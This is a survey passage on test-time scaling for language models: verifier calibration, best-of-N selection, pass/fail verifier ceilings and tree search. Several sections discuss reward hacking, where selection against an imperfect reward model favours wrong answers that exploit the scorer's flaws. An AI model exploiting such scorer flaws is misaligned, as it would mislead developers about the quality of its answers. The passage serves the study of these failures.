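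Calibration within a task is a demanding standard, because every candidate would have to score 0 on a task that the generator never solves. It also implies that candidates with higher scores are correct more often. Dorner and colleagues proved that when this holds, best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows.

### Calibration of the selected answer

The direct way to check a system's reported confidence is to evaluate only the answers it returns. Kim and colleagues do this with best-of-N ECE. For each problem, they record the returned answer's score and whether that answer was correct, then compute the ECE over these pairs in ten bins. In the example with solvable and unsolvable tasks, the ordinary ECE is 0, while the best-of-20 ECE is about 0.35.

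They used this measure to test the multi-sequence verifier (MSV), which scores each candidate using the generator's internal representations of all the sampled answers. MSV is a single transformer layer that also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. They trained it on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems. The table compares MSV with the probe, which scores each candidate separately. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME is a harder contest for strong high-school students.

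| Benchmark | Probe: ECE, all candidates | Probe: best-of-64 ECE | MSV: best-of-64 ECE | Probe: best-of-64 accuracy | MSV: best-of-64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.073 | 0.185 | 0.132 | 74.3% | 76.1% |
| AIME | 0.102 | 0.301 | 0.075 | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.121 | 0.419 | 0.130 | 33.4% | 35.4% |

Selection multiplied the probe's calibration error by about 2.5 to 3.5. ECE does not measure the direction of an error, but the winner's curse suggests that the probe was overconfident. If all its errors on Omni-MATH were overconfident, the answers it selected scored about 0.75 on average, although only a third of them were correct.

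A version of MSV given only one candidate at a time did no better than the probe, with best-of-64 errors of 0.213, 0.316 and 0.450 on the three benchmarks. The improvement therefore seems to come from access to the other candidates. In the earlier example, the task is almost certainly solvable if 18 of 20 candidates score 0.9, and almost certainly not if only two do. A verifier given the whole set can lower the scores of those two, which may be why the other candidates help.

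Kim and colleagues argue that better calibration improves selection. Both improved in their results, but rescaling the probe's scores could not have raised its accuracy. MSV also discriminates better, with an AUC of 0.929 on Omni-MATH against the probe's 0.884. On AIME, the calibration error of the selected answers fell by three-quarters while accuracy rose by only two percentage points, so the benefit was mainly that users could tell which answers to trust.

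For scores that are not probabilities, the size of the winner's curse depends on what *Decision System Engineering* calls reliability, the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. Reliability was 50% in the earlier model with normal errors. If it were 90%, with the same error variance, the overstatement for the best of 100 candidates would fall from 1.77 to 0.79.

### Thresholds and comparisons between tasks

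A rule that compares scores across tasks needs a given score to mean the same thing on every task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by pooling 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and keeping the 30% that a reward model scored highest. Human annotators had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The responses selected using each of the six main reward models had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

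They also trained reward models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, the version trained without this target ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly compared with 75.3%. But the responses it selected from the pool had ratings 0.118 points lower, so a developer who chose a reward model by its within-prompt accuracy would have picked the one that selected worse responses. The experiment concerned data selection, but a system that divides a sampling budget among questions also has to compare scores across questions. It must also estimate how much another sample would help, since a low score may mean either that the system should keep trying or that the task is hopeless.

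The performance of a system that accepts any candidate scoring above a threshold depends on the true and false positive rates at that threshold. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that at a given acceptance rate, the shortfall from perfect selection shrinks in proportion to the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Miscalibration does no harm if the developer sets the threshold on representative data, but these rates can change when the generator does. Iyengar found that for 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the pattern disappeared.

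Thresholds can also fail on new kinds of task. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) set score thresholds on GSM8K, below which the system declines to answer, and tested them on science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. For a small Qwen model, the target was an error rate of at most 64% among accepted answers, a lax limit equal to the model's overall error rate on GSM8K. With a probe as the scorer, 75% of the model's accepted answers on ARC-Challenge were wrong. A larger Qwen model had a limit of 16%, and only 6% of its accepted answers on ARC-Challenge were wrong.

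Abstaining also has a downside, because it can discard correct work. In Iyengar's coding data, a single run resolved 32.5% of issues. Submitting only runs that scored at least 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct runs and there was no second attempt to replace them.

A stopping rule applies a threshold repeatedly, which gives errors more chances to occur. If the system in the example with solvable and unsolvable tasks kept drawing until some candidate scored 0.9, it would eventually find one on every task, and only half of the returned answers would be correct. Good scores can still save a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues ran 64 solutions in parallel and stopped as soon as any intermediate answer passed a threshold. On MATH, a version of MSV matched the best accuracy of the single-candidate verifiers in less than half the time.

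Combining scores requires a common scale. Suppose two candidates answer 16 with scores of 0.5 each and one answers 12 with a score of 0.9. Adding up the scores for each answer selects 16, by 1.0 to 0.9. If the scores are squared first, which keeps their order, the same rule selects 12, by 0.81 to 0.50. The developer also has to know how often the scorers are wrong about the same answers. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so agreement among judges was weaker evidence than their number suggests.

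The table lists what each use requires of the score and which changes to its scale would do harm.

| Use of the score | Property it needs | Harmful changes of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Choose within a task | Mostly correct candidates at the very top of the task's score range | None that are strictly increasing and the same for all the task's candidates |
| Accept at a threshold | High true positive rate and low false positive rate at that threshold, for the current generator and type of task | Any, unless the threshold moves with it |
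| Abstain | Calibration of selected answers near the threshold | Any, unless the threshold moves with it |
| Stop sampling | Calibration of the highest score so far, at every point where the system may stop | Any, unless the threshold moves with it |
| Divide a budget | Comparability across tasks, and an estimate of how much further draws would help | Any that differ between tasks |
| Combine scores | A common scale, and knowledge of how far errors coincide | Any that are non-linear or differ between scorers |
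| Report confidence to a person | Calibration of the selected answers, with the generator and N in actual use | Any |

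## Why more samples can stop helping or do harm

Coverage rises with every extra sample as long as the generator is sometimes right, but the accuracy of the returned answer may not. Accuracy levels off below coverage if a fixed share of wrong candidates gets past the verifier, and it falls if the highest-scoring candidates are wrong more often than those scored just below them.

### The ceiling under a pass/fail verifier

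Some verifiers, such as test suites or yes-or-no judges, only accept or reject. Suppose a system draws N candidates and returns a random one of those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

Let p be the generator's accuracy, τ the verifier's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). At least one of N candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever accepted candidate the system picks, its chance of being correct is a/s. Iyengar multiplies the two probabilities to get the success rate:

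S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a is 0.18 and s is 0.22.

| Candidates | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.999 |

The success rate never exceeds a/s, about 0.82, because extra draws make it more likely that something passes the verifier but don't make an accepted candidate more likely to be right. A trial at small N would barely reveal this problem, because at N = 3 a verifier that accepted no wrong candidates would do only 2 percentage points better, compared with 18 points at large N.

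The ceiling depends on p and on the ratio τ/f, which is 18 here. Accepting every correct candidate would raise the ceiling only to 0.83, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 0.90. Repeated sampling achieves least on the questions where a single attempt is least likely to succeed. On a harder question with p = 0.02, for example, the same verifier has a ceiling of 0.27, because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1.

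*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports how much accuracy is lost to a noisy verifier on 512 GSM8K questions, with 32 samples each from a model of about 1 billion parameters. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77.2%, which equals the coverage. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random reduced this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 28.7%. If all the questions were equally hard, the formula would predict about 70% with 10% of the verdicts flipped. The measured figure is probably lower because the questions differ in difficulty and the hard ones have much lower ceilings. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer reached 21.3%, just 0.4 percentage points above a single answer.

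According to Iyengar, Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that when unit tests are the verifier, wrong programs that pass the tests limit what repeated sampling can achieve, and the best number of attempts is often small. Iyengar ran a related check on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, judging correctness by an extended set of tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Developers who change generators can reset the threshold on a score, but not on a test suite that only returns pass or fail.

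The formula gives no reason to stop sampling early, because it counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. In practice, a wrong answer is often worse. On a question that the generator can't solve, the system returns a wrong answer with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f = 0.05, this is 5% for one draw, 40% for ten and 99% for 100. These errors replace abstentions, so they don't change the success rate.

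A majority vote among several judge calls raises the ceiling only if it lowers the ratio of false to true acceptances. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The average ceiling stayed at 72%. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%.

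Majority voting among the candidates' own answers needs no verifier, but it also levels off. On 128 MATH problems with up to 10,000 samples each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Iyengar reports that voting accuracy stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains the gap. A large vote picks the generator's most common answer, so it succeeds only when that answer is right. If 30% of the answers to a question are right but 40% share the same mistake, a larger vote is more likely to pick the mistake. A perfect verifier could close the 55-point gap, but the gap doesn't measure the errors of any actual reward model.

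### Measured declines

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a fixed "gold" reward model as the true reward and trained proxy reward models on its labels. As N grew, the proxy score of the selected answer kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell. Because the gold model was also learned, the experiment couldn't show whether people would have found the answers worse.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found declines in accuracy when they checked final answers against known solutions. They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used OASST, a small reward model, to choose among them. The table shows their results for ordinary best-of-N, the baseline for their own remedy. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics.

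| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

With two other small reward models, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward models' preference for long answers that look careful. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a wrong step-by-step solution first among 1,000 responses. On another question, it ranked a short, correct solution 976th. The wrong solution also ignored the required answer format. If correct answers were marked wrong because of their format, part of the decline would come from formatting errors rather than reasoning errors.

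Khalaf and colleagues constructed a case in which true reward falls as best-of-N draws more samples. They took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, a tuned, softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

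### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues also tried to prove that true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. They replace each score with its percentile u among the generator's outputs, which requires that no two outputs tie, and assume that true reward is a bounded function of u. They also require that a larger N shifts probability steadily towards higher percentiles, which best-of-N does. For example, the density of the winner's percentile at N = 20 divided by its density at N = 10 is 2u^10, which rises with u.

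They conclude that the average true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it does not make a decline inevitable, because it allows steady improvement.

The theorem is also too strong as worded. Suppose that on one question the candidates in the top 0.1% of scores are correct, those from there down to the 90th percentile are wrong, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are correct, and the rest are wrong. The accuracy of best-of-N is then

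0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

The curve rises from 40% at N = 1 to 61% at N = 3, falls to 5% around N = 45, and rises again to 63% at N = 1,000, even though the example meets all the stated assumptions.

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of candidates at percentile u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the best-of-N curve changes direction no more often than Q does. If Q never falls, extra samples never do harm on average. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-N curve has at most one peak.

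After N draws, a new candidate changes the result only if it scores higher than the best so far. The chance that the best so far lies below percentile u and the new candidate lies above it is u^N · (1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1). Whether the eleventh draw helps therefore depends mostly on whether Q rises or falls around the 91st percentile, and the effect of the 101st draw depends mostly on Q around the 99th. As N grows, the best-of-N curve follows Q toward higher percentiles, but each point averages Q over a wide range of percentiles, which can smooth out turns in Q but cannot create new ones.

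### Score tails and the ROC curve

When answers are either right or wrong, the reward model's ROC curve shows whether accuracy can decline with more samples. The curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. A higher score is then never weaker evidence that an answer is right, and Dorner and colleagues ruled out a decline in this case. A decline requires a non-concave curve, such as one that starts out flat because the highest scores go mostly to wrong answers.

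A very small flat stretch is enough to make more samples stop helping or do harm. In the earlier example, candidates with the verifier's top score of 0.9 were correct 60% of the time. If 1% of all candidates exploited a flaw in that verifier and scored 0.99 despite being wrong, its AUC would fall only from 0.77 to 0.76.

| Candidates | Accuracy without the flaw | Accuracy with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
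| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 58% | 53% |
| 100 | 60% | 22% |
| 500 | 60% | 0.4% |

When the reward model has the flaw, accuracy peaks at N = 8 or 9 and then falls sharply, because a large sample almost always contains a wrong answer that the flaw causes the model to score highly.

Real scores take many values, so the effect of drawing more samples depends on how quickly high scores become rare among correct and wrong candidates. Gui and colleagues analyse scores that add an error to a bounded true reward. In the example below, the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the generator is right 20% of the time. The second column gives the slope of the ROC curve as it approaches the origin.

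| Errors in the score | Slope near the origin | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, equally spread for right and wrong answers | Grows without limit | Keeps rising towards 100% |
| Laplace with scale 1 | 2.7 | Rises and levels off at 40% |
| Heavy-tailed, equally spread | 1 | Rises, then returns to 20% |
| Normal, more widely spread for wrong answers | 0 | Ends up falling towards 0% |

Suppose a correct answer scores one point higher than a wrong one before error is added. The wrong answer then needs one more point of error to reach the same score. With normal errors, each extra point reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a very high score is strong evidence of a correct answer. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls exponentially with size, each extra point reduces the probability by the same factor, e (about 2.7). With heavy-tailed errors, whose probability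 falls only as a power of their size, an extra point barely changes the probability at extreme scores. The highest scores then carry almost no information about correctness, and best-of-N does no better than a random draw. If wrong answers have more widely spread scores than correct ones, the very highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers.

Simulations by Gui and colleagues matched these predictions. They also show that overall ranking accuracy may be a poor guide to whether true reward will decline. In one case where it did, the scores still ordered about 83% of pairs correctly.

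Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the decline sets in when both sets of scores are normal. Let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w those of wrong answers. The highest of N normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

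N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This estimate gives only the rough scale of the turning point, and it leaves out the generator's accuracy. It is also very sensitive to the difference in spread between the scores of correct and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, N* is about 7. If theirs is 1.25, N* is about 3,000. Two reward models with similar benchmark scores could therefore have turning points at very different values of N.

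### Why small N doesn't predict large N

Accuracy at small N tells us very little about how well a verifier handles the highest-scoring candidates. Gui and colleagues show that if two verifiers differ only in how they treat the top share δ of candidates, their accuracies can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N, the probability that a sample of N includes at least one of those candidates. For δ = 0.01%, this limit is 1 percentage point at N = 100 and 63 points at N = 10,000.

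This explains Dorner and colleagues' result that the same early curve can lead to 0% or 100% accuracy. They also proved that, for rejection sampling, results up to a given average number of draws are compatible with both complete failure and perfect accuracy at stricter thresholds.

Whether accuracy rises or falls at the first increase in N doesn't predict the eventual trend either. The first change depends on the AUC, while the eventual trend depends on the highest scores. Yano and colleagues point out that accuracy can therefore fall at first and later rise, or the reverse. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, with errors only slightly heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, true reward was still rising at N = 512, although their theorem implies that it must eventually return to the level of a random draw.

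Labelling more candidates helps only if some of them have scores in the relevant range. A developer has to label about 30,000 candidates for a single question to have a 95% chance of including even one from the top 0.01%.

Forecasts are more accurate when the developer knows how the verifier fails. Iyengar used 32 samples per problem to predict success at up to 8,192 samples for simulated pass/fail verifiers. A model based on the accept/reject formula missed by 1.9 points on average, while a power law fitted to the early results missed by 7.6 because it kept predicting growth. But the simulation fixed the verifiers' error rates in advance, so the accepted candidates could not get worse as N grew. When the system chose a coding agent's highest-scoring run among up to 16, the power law was more accurate, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3 for the accept/reject model.

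### Strong reward models at practical N

Many developers with a good reward model will see no decline at any N within their compute budget. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Gui and colleagues, who tested 13 reward models on five public benchmarks, with 32 responses per prompt. The benchmarks covered mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. In 59 of the 65 pairings of reward model and benchmark, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response.

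In a separate test, they drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and GSM8K. None of the four reward models showed a statistically supported decline when given both the question and the answer. The decline that Yu and colleagues measured on GSM8K is therefore not a general feature of that benchmark. It may come from their small reward models, the generator or the larger N.

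The six exceptions among the 65 combinations were all in programming. With Nemotron-340B, the largest reward model, accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points by N = 32. With Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, it fell by 16.5 and 17.1 points. For these three models, taking a single random program was more accurate than using the model to select from any larger number of samples. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points. Even a large reward model can therefore reduce accuracy at a modest N, and good results in mathematics don't guarantee good results in code.

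The reward model's input format can also affect whether more samples help. When the researchers gave the Tulu reward model only the answers to the MATH-500 problems, without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 points by N = 256. When they kept the usual chat format and masked the question, the decline was no longer statistically clear. They warn that the changed format may have contributed to the decline, along with the missing question.

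Evidence at larger N is less reassuring. Yano and colleagues used six reward models that rank near the top of a public benchmark to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Accuracy often improved slowly, levelled off or fell while coverage kept rising. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If scores are normally distributed, this wider spread means that accuracy eventually falls as N grows. The paper doesn't report how often accuracy fell, and the normal approximation is least reliable at the extreme scores that determine which response is selected.

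A developer can check for this problem by labelling a sample of candidates and comparing the accuracy of the top-scoring ones with the overall average. In Gui and colleagues' data, this comparison predicted where a smaller N would do better, with an AUC of 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well, at 0.97. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, was not a useful predictor, with an AUC of 0.36.

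A test that finds no problem at N = 32 covers only best-of-N with up to 32 candidates. A stepwise search can move much further from the generator's usual outputs, so it may reach scores that never occurred in the test.

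## Tree search: scoring unfinished attempts

Best-of-N uses the score once, on finished candidates. Tree search uses it after every step to decide which unfinished solutions to extend, so a wrong score can stop the generator from writing the right answer. Unfinished solutions are also harder to score because their endings haven't been written yet.

### What a score for half a solution estimates

Suppose a developer samples 100 solutions to the baker's problem. Of these, 40 begin with "3 × 12 = 36", and 36 of those 40 reach the right answer. A model that predicts the final label from the opening alone must give all 40 the same score, and the squared error is smallest when that score is 0.9, the share that reached the right answer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) proves that, in general, if training attaches the final label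 to every partial solution, the best-fitting score is the probability that the generator will finish that partial solution correctly. A model trained this way is therefore a value model whenever it scores partial work.

The proof requires training on unfinished text. If a model is trained only on finished solutions, nothing in its training determines how it scores partial ones. The value also depends on the generator. The opening "20 − 12 = 8" has a low value if the generator rarely recovers from it, and a higher one if a stronger generator usually corrects the mistake. If a developer upgrades the generator but keeps the value model, the search still relies on estimates of the old generator's chances of success.

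In practice, many searches use a process reward model as if its scores were values, although a correct step can lead nowhere.

Value-guided search can be very effective. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. Yu, Gao and Wang's 7-billion-parameter system solved 78.7% of these puzzles with 20 candidates per step. Without search, the same generator solved 11% with a single answer and 11.7% with a majority vote over 100 answers. For each number of candidates, they report the best result among several search widths, which slightly inflates the score but can't explain a gap this large.

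### Beam search compares solutions of equal length

A step-level beam search has K candidates at each step and keeps b of them. The generator then writes K/b continuations of each kept path, which gives K candidates again. The search follows a single path if b = 1, and it becomes best-of-N if b = K, because it then discards nothing until the end.

Beam search compares candidates with the same number of steps, and only the order of their scores matters. As with best-of-N, applying a strictly increasing function to the scores therefore doesn't change the selection, even if the function differs from one depth to the next. For example, if a value model overrates every first step by 0.3, beam search still keeps the same candidates.

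This no longer holds if the search ranks paths by the sum of their scores or compares solutions of different lengths. Best-first search compares solutions of different lengths because, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines it, it repeatedly extends the unfinished solution with the highest score anywhere in the tree. It may therefore compare a two-step opening with a nearly complete solution, so a score of 0.7 has to mean the same thing at both depths.

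*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares beam search with best-first search on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model. Beam search answered 71.8% correctly and best-first search 46.0%. Best-first search also completed fewer solutions. It may have kept returning to openings that the reward model scored too highly, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

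### Monte Carlo tree search depends on the scale

Monte Carlo tree search never discards a branch for good. It decides how often to visit each one. At every fork, it follows the branch with the highest value of

V + c · √(ln N / n).

Here V is the branch's average score so far, n is the number of visits to the branch, and N is the number of visits to the fork (not the number of candidates, as in best-of-N). The developer sets the constant c. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second grows for branches that the search has rarely visited.

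The search can score a new position at the edge of the tree by having the generator finish the solution and scoring the result, or by applying a value model directly to the position. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) describes the second method as more efficient. The search then uses the new score v to update each position on the path back to the root, replacing its average score V with (nV + v)/(n + 1), where n is its visit count, and then adding one to n.

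Suppose a fork has two branches. Branch A leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, and the value model scores it 0.6. Branch B does so only 30% of the time, but the value model scores it 0.8 and makes the same error on everything further down. Set c to 0.5. Because the search always follows the branch with the higher total, the two totals stay nearly equal, and the visit counts solve

0.6 + 0.5 · √(ln N / n_A) = 0.8 + 0.5 · √(ln N / n_B).

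Out of 1,000 visits, A receives about 30. Multiplying all scores by 0.1 doesn't change their ranking, so best-of-N would make the same choices, but tree search would give A about 340 visits.

| Total visits | Visits to A, with scores of 0.6 and 0.8 | Visits to A, with scores of 0.06 and 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 340 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,700 |

Adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Multiplying the scores by 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying c by ten, so a developer can undo it by retuning c. Temperature scaling and other non-linear recalibrations are harder to undo because they stretch some differences between scores and shrink others.

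The smaller scale helps in this example only because B's score is wrong. If B really were the better branch, the search would waste 340 visits on A instead of 30. The search can divide its visits sensibly only if differences in score match differences in the chance of success. An overconfident value model makes it concentrate on whichever branch scores highest early on, and an underconfident one makes it spread its visits almost evenly.

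In the first column, where the value model is wrong, A's share of the visits falls from 12% to 3% to 0.5% as the budget grows.

Some systems back up the highest score found below a branch instead of the average. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for tasks with a yes-or-no check, such as running code, and the average for domains with noisier scores, such as mathematics. With a noisy score, taking the maximum introduces the winner's curse at every level of the tree. Averaging reduces independent errors, but B's error is the same on every visit, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

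### Errors compound over steps

At every step, a beam search has to keep at least one path that can still lead to the right answer. If it does so with probability 0.95 each time, the chance that it still has one is about 60% after ten steps (0.95^10) and 21% after 30.

That can still be better than drawing a single sample. If an ordinary solution stays valid with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps, a single sample succeeds 35% of the time, while a search that raises the probability to 0.95 per step succeeds 60% of the time. But eight independent samples contain at least one correct solution 97% of the time. To match that, a beam of eight would have to keep a valid path with probability of nearly 0.997 at every step. If widening the beam raises the probability only to 0.98, the beam ends with a correct solution 82% of the time. Paths in a beam tend to fail together because they share their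 early steps and depend on the same value model.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse a single selection. They treat the score as the true value plus a bounded bias and normal noise. A search that keeps one path fails whenever any dead end outscores every viable candidate. Suppose there is one viable candidate, and its true value exceeds that of the dead ends by two standard deviations of the noise. It has a 92% chance of outscoring one dead end, a 71% chance of outscoring all of seven, and a 38% chance of outscoring all of 63. Extra candidates can therefore do harm on questions where viable steps are rare, but they can help where they add viable steps in proportion.

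A wider beam reduces the risk because dead ends would have to fill every place in it, but Joo and Klabjan show that some risk remains. Their method balances high scores with variety when choosing which paths to keep, and it improved search guided by process reward models by 17–35% on average.

### Search against independent samples

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how these errors affect real searches. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. For each generator, they trained a value model on the outcomes of sampled solutions and a process reward model on a public set of step labels. They then compared b paths from a beam search with b independent samples on coverage, not on the accuracy of a final choice.

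With one path, search was well ahead of independent sampling. On MATH, independent sampling overtook value-model search at four samples and led by about 20 points at 32. On GSM8K, it led by about 10 points at 32 samples. Search guided by process reward models trailed independent sampling at 32 samples by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. The researchers suspect that noise and gaps in the step labels made the process reward models worse.

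The next table breaks down the results for DeepSeekMath with a value model. It gives the coverage of search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points. For the last two rows, the researchers left all problems of that level out of training.

| MATH problems | One path | 32 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
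| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The deficit is largest on hard and unfamiliar problems, where correct solutions are rare and guidance should save the most effort. Raising the number of candidates per step while keeping eight paths didn't help either, and sometimes lowered coverage.

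To find out why searches failed, the researchers had the generator finish each partial solution four times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They called a partial solution valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed value-model searches, valid partial solutions were available at some step and the search dropped all of them. In the rest, the generator had produced none. These labels are rough, because a partial solution with a 5% chance of success has only a 56% chance of reaching the right answer at least once in 16 completions, and a completion can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. But the share of failures in which the search dropped every valid partial solution is so high in every setting that the value model is very likely the main problem.

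A further test supports this. Instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates out of 64, the researchers picked eight at random, with an adjustable preference for high scores. At the weakest preference, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0. This almost random choice kept a valid path more often than the value model's top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points in both settings with unfamiliar problems, possibly because the top eight often resemble one another, so a single misjudgement can fill the whole beam with invalid paths.

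The comparison favors search because each path in the beam required generating eight candidates per step. It also puts search at a disadvantage, because a system that draws 32 independent samples still has to find the correct one among them.

Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the returned answer and also found no advantage for search. Selecting among eight complete solutions by their final score gave 72.7%, beam search about 72% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the searches generated considerably more text. The process reward model's score correlated with the correctness of the answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search makes its first cuts using the less reliable early scores, which best-of-N avoids by scoring complete solutions.

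These results are compatible with the large gains on the Game of 24, where each puzzle takes only three operations, so errors have few chances to compound, and ordinary sampling almost never succeeds. Both unfavourable studies used models with 7 billion parameters, and Yu, Li and Wang note that larger value models or more training data might reduce the failures.

### Value models with a measure of uncertainty

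A value model may give a valid path a score of 0.3 after training on many similar paths, or on none. If the search could distinguish these cases, it could explore unfamiliar paths more often. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, add a random component to the value model's last layer. They train the layer to cancel this component on familiar kinds of text. On unfamiliar text, the layer cancels it only partly, so repeated draws give different scores.

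To choose which paths to keep, the search draws one random version of the value model, scores all the candidate paths with it and keeps the highest-scoring one. It repeats this with new draws until it has b different paths. A path with an uncertain value scores highest in some draws even if its average score is mediocre. The table gives coverage on GSM8K with Mistral 7B.

| Paths | Independent samples | Ordinary value model | Uncertainty-aware value model |
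|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The method removes most of the deficit when the search keeps 16 paths, but loses nearly 8 points when it keeps only one. Even with 16 paths, it only matches independent sampling, which generates much less text. The method reduced selection failures by 14% where valid paths were rarest and by 6% elsewhere.

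The results depend heavily on how the search uses uncertainty. Ranking candidates by average score plus one standard deviation, a common way to encourage exploration, did worse than ignoring uncertainty. It puts the most uncertain candidates first even when their average scores are poor. The experiments don't include the simple random choice that had helped in the team's earlier paper, so part of the gain may come from randomness rather than from the value model's uncertainty estimates.

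The researchers report that the method is ineffective on MATH, where the value model is too poor for uncertainty to help much. The method also can't help when the value model is confidently wrong, because every random version of the model then makes the same mistake.

### When a larger tree gives worse answers

AlphaZero-style Go programs combine Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value model, and *Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023) adapted the approach to language models. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran this search with larger budgets than before, using Llama2-7B as the generator. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K and that of ReSCALE, their repaired version.

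| Budget | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

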